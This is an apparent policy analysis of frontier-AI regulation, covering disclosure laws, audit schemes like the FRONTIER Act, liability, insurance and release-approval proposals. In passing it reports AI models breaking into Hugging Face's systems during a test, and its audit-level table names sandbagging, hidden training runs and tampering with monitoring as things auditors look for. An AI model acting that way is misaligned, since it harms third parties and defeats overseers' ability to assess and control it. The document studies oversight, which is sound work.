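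An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a cover-up would not get these special protections, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so the state will depend more on what companies choose to disclose.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest defence of this design. Because companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. As officials learn which precautions work, they can write firmer rules with less risk of locking in a useless requirement.

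SB 53 is weaker on verification than on trust. It gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries and incident reports, but no power to test a model or demand the evaluations behind a summary. According to the Carnegie analysis, California must strengthen its evaluation system and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. New York has started similar work with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reported.

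They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, and they write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Their argument therefore supports disclosure as a first step and leaves room for requiring permission later. Since working on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

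### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had already argued that the law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Their sample statute covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare developers with banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

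Many risks arise from the company as a whole, and a rule about individual models would miss them. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below any legal threshold.

Regulating companies rather than models also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers keep updating and combining old ones. A company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had discovered, and report separately before a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. SB 53 is a hybrid, since it uses a model's training computation to identify developers and their revenue to pick out the large ones. Revenue is an awkward choice because a start-up that spent $3 billion on training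 before it sold anything would escape the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers, though they still want special rules for the largest firms.

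Their proposal doesn't settle whether developers should need permission. They say it would fit anything from simple transparency to the kind of supervision nuclear plants face, so a government could require a company to publish a report or to get a licence.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 also applies to companies, but only to the six that signed it with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the National Law Review, each company made four commitments:

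1. to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models gaining access to systems in unintended ways;
2. to give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. to have an independent committee of the board oversee the auditors' reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

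The accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not require companies to publish the audits. But the Cato Institute thinks a public promise may be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had examined its controls, the FTC could easily act against it.

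Most failures would be less clear-cut. The companies promised "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether they were. A company could also withdraw its promise openly, and a company that never signed made no promise. SB 53 gives California a firmer basis for a case. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a consumer was misled.

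Cato prefers the accord to a licence but warns about how the government might enforce it. The text does not specify what officials may do to a company that falls short, and Cato asks whether they might again use export controls as a market ban.

### Making developers pay

SB 1047 would have put a duty of reasonable care into statute and let California's attorney general seek damages for critical harms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act add little to existing liability law. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over breaches, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Victims would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury.

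Courts can use a published framework to see what the developer considered prudent, and Cato adds that audits would help them distinguish recklessness from a true accident. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Officials don't have to work out what that precaution is, which is attractive when they know less than the company.

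The standard objection is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and that a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance. The precaution saves the public an average of $5 billion a year (half of 1% of $1 trillion), so the developer ought to take it. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can't lose more than that. The precaution saves them only $250 million a year on average, and they are better off without it. (The figures are invented.)

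With these numbers, the precaution would pay for itself only if the owners had at least $200 billion at stake, or $400 billion if victims could prove their case only half the time. Liability therefore works better on the richest developers, whose owners have a great deal to lose, than on small newcomers. This is a problem for opponents of licensing, who most want to protect newcomers from it.

Compulsory insurance is the usual reply. Suppose the law required the $50 billion company to insure the other $950 billion of possible damage. A fair premium would be $9.5 billion a year without the precaution and $4.75 billion with it. Adding that $4.75 billion saving to the $250 million that the owners already save would make the precaution worth the full $5 billion to them. In this example, even partial cover would make the precaution worth taking if it were above $150 billion.

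Private insurers probably could not cover losses near $950 billion, and they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They would also have to inspect the developer, because a premium that doesn't depend on the developer's care gives it no reason to be careful.

If the law forbids release without insurance, an insurer can stop a release by refusing cover. The developer would then still need permission, but from a private company instead of an official. Reactor operators in the United States need both insurance, under the Price-Anderson Act, and a licence from the nuclear regulator.

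## The case for making independent audit the condition

Supporters of independent audit would also give private firms a say in whether a developer is careful enough, but as inspectors rather than insurers. Auditors with access to confidential records would check the developer's models, safeguards and internal decisions. The government would mostly leave that work to them, but it would decide who may act as an auditor and could revoke that status.

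*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure can't do this job alone, because developers have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. It also argues against relying entirely on government, which may lack the skills, staff and speed. A private auditor can pay engineers more than the civil service does, and it can change its tests for a new kind of model without waiting for new regulations. The US center that tests frontier models has a small budget, which lends this argument some support, although Congress could also increase that budget.

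### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this division of labour in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each regulated company buys the services of one regulator and must follow its rules.

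Suppose the government wants driverless cars to cause no more than a certain number of serious accidents per million miles. One private regulator might inspect the cars' software line by line, while another might monitor the cars on the road and suspend any fleet that brakes late too often. They can compete on price and convenience, but not by offering less safety than the government requires, because each must show the government that its method keeps accidents within the limit or lose its licence.

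Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to produce new regulatory tools, some of which would use AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their work, predicts that AI agents will let small teams do much more. It proposes that competing private bodies try different methods so that society can discover which ones work.

Developers may choose whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. The licence is supposed to prevent this, so the scheme works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a lax one.

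### California regulates the auditors first

An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits in the state of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or accept a client if a financial or other interest is likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the client in the past 12 months.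 Each audit report must give remedies for the deficiencies it identifies, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To become one, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the methods for doing so. It must then report every year on its methods, governance and funding sources.

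A developer that volunteers for an audit gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it over harm its model caused, SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the victim can reply that the auditor missed something. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear, so a company's lawyers can't say in advance how much protection an audit would give. A bad audit might even hurt the company, because a victim's lawyers would want to see the list of deficiencies. Developers that expect a good audit therefore have the most reason to volunteer.

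Newsom went further on 18 September, when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). SB 813 had given the state until 1 January 2028 to certify IVOs, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The order required officials to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. It also asked for advice on four changes to the law:

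- requiring all large frontier developers to have IVOs on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis;
- adding more kinds of loss of control to the incidents that developers must report.

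The advice, which a panel of four experts including Hadfield helped prepare, appeared in November. It recommended compulsory audits by IVOs whose licences the state could revoke. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding until legislators pass them, and legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December.

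### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, starting in 2028. It also sets rules on what the auditor may see and what the company must keep and publish. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

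The most detailed design is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte. Its July text creates two kinds of audit for two sizes of company. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a start-up that spends heavily but has no sales would fall into neither category. It would also avoid the heavier duties of SB 53.

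Large developers would need an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own published safety framework, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

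Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would assess them continuously and report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were *adequate*. It would also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company could not ask for a softer version first.

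To get a licence, an IVO would have to satisfy Commerce's under secretary for AI security that every element of its plan was adequate to keep the risk acceptable. It would lose the licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. This is close to what Hadfield and Clark proposed, and it gives the IVO a business reason to report dangerous models. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the IVO, though, because they could do so only for death or serious physical injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Commerce would therefore have to do most of the disciplining.

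The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers related to catastrophic risk audits. That would probably end Illinois's audits and prevent California from making audits compulsory. If federal officials then licensed lax IVOs, no state could require stricter audits.

Other countries are also moving towards independent audit. In November Australia's government announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. A parliamentary committee there wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the law.

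### Can a failed assessment stop a release?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an adverse audit could not by itself take a model off sale. Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a very large developer's safeguards are inadequate. By 15 March the developer has to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the government a report that includes the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted version of the assessment, but the model stays on sale throughout the month.

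Section 5 of the bill does not oblige the developer to withdraw a model, even if the IVO concludes that the planned fixes are still inadequate. The section sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing the reporting deadlines or misleading the government, but none for running a model that an IVO has found inadequate. The under secretary must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might partly close this gap. The government could order a further assessment, and anyone the model later harmed could use the IVO's opinion in a lawsuit.

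Only the Secretary of Commerce can order a shutdown. If the IVO decides that the inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but does not have to act. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days at a time. A developer that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day.

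The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. On a literal reading, a risk that exists now is imminent even if the harm is far off. A court might well insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

The bill would make this procedure the federal government's only means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline would be unenforceable if it were based on that risk, though officials might try to base it on something else, such as use by a foreign army.

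The timetable also keeps the assessment from working as a permit. Reports are due every six months, and no clause makes a developer wait for one before releasing a new model. An IVO would have to report within seven days if new information about a model overturned an earlier favourable finding. But a developer could launch a model between assessments and replace it before the next. To make audit a condition of deployment, Congress would have to add a short clause forbidding release without a current favourable assessment. The bill's drafters left the decision to stop a model with an official who answers to the president, presumably because they did not want a private company to have a veto.

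### Following a plan and having a good one

The FRONTIER Act's two audits can detect different problems. Suppose a café's food-safety plan says the fridge must stay below 15°C. An auditor who checks compliance with the plan would pass the café if the fridge were at 14°C. A food inspector would fail it, because meat spoils quickly at that temperature.

A compliance audit of an AI developer has the same weakness. If the developer's framework commits it only to "consider appropriate safeguards" when a model shows signs of helping with biological weapons, almost anything the developer does will comply. A rival that promised to keep such a model off the market until three outside teams had failed to break its safeguards could fail the audit by using only two teams. Compulsory compliance audits therefore give a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises. The White House accord invites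 the same problem because it leaves "robust" controls undefined.

Supporters of audit reply that the government should set minimum standards for the frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write the standards and require a review every year. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that California's November proposals also follow the principle that the state, not the companies, should set the baseline. IVOs would then turn the state's standards into tests.

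This answers the objection only if the standards set substantive requirements. The FRONTIER Act lists topics that the federal rules must address, such as how a developer sets its risk thresholds and protects its weights. A rule could address thresholds by only requiring developers to describe them, which would leave developers free to choose lax ones. Fixing the thresholds in the rule would prevent that, but officials would have to know where to set them, and the argument for private auditors began from the worry that officials don't know enough.

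Hadfield and Clark's solution is to have officials specify outcomes and leave the methods to private regulators. That works for road accidents, which are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the government required each private regulator to keep its client's chance of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator whose client had a 1 in 100 chance would still get through ten years without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and would look no worse than a competent rival. The government would have to judge auditors by something it can observe sooner, such as near misses or repeated tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is probably the most practical check in the bill.

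An IVO would also need to know how much risk is acceptable. Under the bill, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This at least makes somebody state the risk. But the test compares totals, so a very useful model can pass while its developer ignores a cheap precaution. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution would halve a 1% yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage. Without it, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a model that brings $30 billion a year in benefits passes, even though the precaution would on average save five times what it costs. The test also allows more danger as models become more useful. A better test would also require the developer to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

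It is also not obvious that a private firm should make this comparison. The bill has the IVO estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, which is a technical job, and also decide whether a new medicine or a faster economy is worth that chance, which is a political one. The under secretary must approve the IVO's methods.

### How much access an auditor needs

Two auditors can both report no serious problems even if one spent three weeks asking a model questions and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor with "black-box" access can send the model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal workings, and "gray-box" access lies in between.

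| Level | What the auditor can see | Length and rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
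| 2. Moderate | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
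| 4. Very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to check whether the company ran them as described, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

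In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the second would be achievable by mid-2026, the third perhaps by early 2027 and the fourth perhaps by late 2027, if investment in the necessary tools began soon.

Estimates of what an audit would cost are very uncertain and may be low. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, excluding salaries, according to The Next Web. But cost is a weak objection for the companies that the FRONTIER Act calls very large, because even the most expensive audit would cost a fraction of one per cent of what they spend on AI.

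Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, such as when the developer updates the model. An annual certificate, like those companies get for their accounts, would be wrong for much of the year.

Brundage and colleagues considered only the two lower levels within reach for 2026, and both assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. That may be reasonable when an audit is voluntary and a bad result has few consequences. If a developer needed a favourable audit to release a model, failure could cost it billions of dollars in sales, and it would have a much stronger motive to hide a training run or show the auditor only its best-behaved systems. A binding audit would therefore need deeper access than an advisory one, probably at the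 third level. At that level, Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves each developer to hire its own IVO.

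## The case for government approval before release

With audits, most models stay on the market unless an auditor reports a problem and an official acts on it. Supporters of government approval would instead keep each new model off the market until an official approves it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this "release gate regulation". Independent bodies, such as government AI institutes, would test the model, and regulators would decide whether the results showed that it was acceptably safe. If the results did not, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

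### Why the state should decide

Liability can make a company pay to rebuild a hospital's computer network, but no payment helps someone who has died in an epidemic, and a court can't stop an engineered virus that is already spreading. Compulsory insurance would help if the company couldn't afford the damages, but it wouldn't solve either of these problems.

Governments have often set up approval bodies only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and was created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think waiting could be fatal with AI, because society might not recover from the first disaster. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that such a disaster is possible. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left think tank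 Third Way, supports compulsory vetting. He concedes that the catastrophic harms are still theoretical but says the hacking abilities are already real.

Some of the evidence about danger is also secret. The danger of a model's advice on growing a bacterium depends partly on who is trying to grow it and what they still lack, and an intelligence agency may know this when the developer does not. According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. However, Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that agencies don't yet have usable arrangements for sharing classified data with the people who test models.

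Approval also shifts the burden of proof from officials to the developer. Under a disclosure law, officials who suspect that a model is dangerous have to find the evidence, mostly from a company that knows far more than they do. An approval law instead requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, and the company can't release the model if the evidence is too weak. Supporters think this is fair because the developer creates the risk and earns the profit. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a law that required such proof would amount to a ban. An approval law therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough.

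### What the power to refuse did for drugs

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical found in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe*. A laboratory of the American Medical Association ran the first toxicity test after doctors in Oklahoma had reported deaths. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

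The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, that much of the agency's influence comes from its power to reject drugs. Companies design their clinical trials to produce the evidence FDA reviewers will want, so the agency shapes research years before it receives an application.

A developer deciding whether to run a thorough test for dangerous abilities faces a similar choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the test costs $50 million, the release is worth $1 billion to the company, and there is a one-in-five chance that the test will show the model to be too dangerous to sell. If the developer may release the model without the test, running it costs the company $250 million on average, which is the $50 million fee plus a fifth of $1 billion. The company does better to skip the test unless it expects the test to save it at least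 that much in damages. If the test is required for release, running it gains the company $750 million on average, because otherwise it cannot sell the model. The company would still have little reason to run tests the regulator does not require.

### The gates in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* applies the idea to frontier models but takes most of its design from the way the FAA certifies a new type of aircraft. A developer would go through five steps:

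1. It enters the process if it plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation.
2. Before training, it describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator authorises training once it has verified the agreed safety and security measures.
3. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator draws up a "certification basis", a list of specific requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
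4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
5. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets out how the developer may deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

The regulator sets the requirements before the test results are in, so the developer can't pick only the tests that its model will pass. But the regulator then has to write requirements for an unfinished model. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating the model's abilities at checkpoints during training, which would at least reveal some surprises early.

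A regulator that authorises training would also know about models that a company never sells, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. A company could still ignore the rules, and *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised deployment, including deployment inside the company, among its five main challenges. It recommends better tracking of large-scale computing and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The other four challenges are writing a complete list of requirements, devising reliable experiments, finding a better filter than computation, and not slowing American companies down too much.

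Writing the requirements is probably the hardest of these. The FAA can draw on a century of crash investigations, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model would cause a catastrophe. Even the FAA's record is worse than it looks. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, and the period ends before the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67.

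### Why an FDA for AI might not work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation like that used for drugs would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it in a simple way.

One of their reasons is that the product is hard to define because a model, unlike a pill with a fixed formula, changes with every update and new tool. Another is that researchers can't yet list all the harms a model might do, let alone estimate how likely each one is. A drug trial measures how often harm occurs among a sample of patients, but running a larger trial would not solve this problem for models.

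Carpenter and Ezell also note that the risks can spread. A drug trial mostly endangers its volunteers, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Finally, one company may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third connect it to people's bank accounts, so it is unclear who should apply for approval and who holds the evidence.

They do not rule approval out, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems. The danger that harm will spread is arguably a reason to require approval earlier, before training or risky tests. The unknown odds weaken the case for approval more, because a regulator that can't say what evidence would satisfy it may approve nearly everything or refuse on instinct.

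### What officials could refuse under the American proposals

On the day President Trump signed his voluntary review scheme, Gottheimer (2026) said in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that it "lacks real teeth". In September, Gottheimer announced a compulsory scheme, the American AI Security Act, and said it was not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

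The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would give the NSA their models and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. MeriTalk's list of these abilities does not include escaping human control, which the state disclosure laws cover.

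The duty to carry out the NSA's recommendations gives the agency something close to a power to refuse, because it could recommend a safeguard that the developer cannot yet build. But it would lose that power if it missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with the extension. The 1938 drug law also set a short deadline, giving the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

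The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, looks stricter. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

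However, the bill sets no pass mark. The department would test the model and send the developer a report on its risks, but could not stop a developer that cooperated fully from releasing the model, even if it had done badly on every test. The bill also does not say whether the developer must wait for the tests to finish. The senators seem to have wanted evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", including possible nationalisation.

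OpenAI proposed a similar review in June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal law that Khan examines clause by clause. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. It could not block a release, but developers would have to publish its findings and their response. If CAISI did not finish its evaluation in time, developers could deploy without penalty.

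Khan thinks such a review would be closer to advisory than mandatory. A developer could still release a model after CAISI published a warning against it, and a lawsuit afterwards would not undo a catastrophe. Khan also objects that the review would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. Gottheimer's bill has such an extension, but the developer can still release the model when it ends.

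Sexton, writing for Third Way, proposes a simpler rule under which a model that fails its review stays off the market. Either CAISI or a government-licensed private auditor could do the review. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Sexton writes that he does not want to give the government "a standing veto", but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan, because someone has to block a model that fails. He may mean that the reviewer should be independent of the White House.

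### Anthropic asks for a power to block

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department cut off two of its models, Anthropic said that the government should have "the legal authority to block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026), it meant models that could enable biological weapons, major cyberattacks, uncontrolled behaviour or dangerous automated research. Anthropic (2026) also called for compulsory testing, outside evaluators and continuing disclosure. Quartz (2026) reported that these duties would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* added that fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

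A power to block a release is narrower than a requirement for prior approval, because the developer may release its model unless officials act. The draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress is narrower still, because it leaves the decision to a federal judge and sets a high threshold of harm.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic would have to follow the rules too, but a newcomer would find it much harder to pay for the tests. A leading developer's support therefore shows that it thinks it could tolerate the rules, but shows little about whether they would make anyone safer.

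### Political abuse and capture

Critics who expect officials to favour some companies over others cite the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration "fumbling toward" ever more drastic uses of state power against the industry, and Anthropic in particular. Sexton asks whether officials would have sent OpenAI the same order after a similar report about its GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable.

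Supporters of approval reply that a statute would leave officials less discretion. This argument is persuasive if the reviewer can publish most of its reasoning. It is weaker for the NSA, because the agency is a good reviewer due to its secret information, and outsiders who lack that information would find it hard to tell a sound refusal from a vindictive one.

Courts have partly solved this problem for foreign investment. After the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms on security grounds, a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An approval law could give developers the same right and let a judge read the classified evidence in private.

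The opposite worry is capture, in which the companies come to control their regulator. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with AI developers, partly from measurements the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever designs a benchmark for dangerous progress effectively decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI would also have to hire people from the leading laboratories, since few others have the necessary expertise, and some of those hires would later return to the laboratories.

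Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods and have outsiders validate them, while keeping the final say itself. Khan also stresses conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods for staff who move between government and industry. Such rules would help, though CAISI would still depend on the companies for access to their models. Regulatory capture may do more damage under an approval law than under a disclosure law, because the public is likely to take official approval as a sign that a model is safe.

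### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, a developer could challenge an approval law as a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher discuss the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written because export rules classed encryption with weapons. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. The appeals court distinguished between code that people read and code that only instructs a machine, and the case ended without setting a binding precedent. Model weights look more like instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect them, though it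 probably does protect the algorithms behind a model and the text people write with it. Both favour restricting dangerous models, and a developer's lawyers would no doubt read the precedents differently.

Even if a court treated a model's release as speech, Mark and Scher expect an approval requirement to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing procedure that courts judge less strictly than a ban on a particular message. Such procedures need safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a state could review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, a court could promptly review the decision, and the censor bore the burden of proof.

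These safeguards conflict with the case for approval. They favour short deadlines like those in Gottheimer's bill, which make a review easier to defend in court but easier to evade. They also put the burden of proof on the government, but supporters of approval want it on the developer. A strong approval law is therefore much more likely to survive a legal challenge if judges accept that weights are not speech.

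Congress would have to pass a new law to require approval before release, because courts don't let agencies claim powers of great economic or political importance without its clear authorization. Mark and Scher think the slow procedures for making federal rules are a bigger obstacle to such approval than the First Amendment.

### Who would do the reviewing?

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, and others put it at $10 million. He wants at least $100 million. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have given CAISI the statutory basis it lacks.

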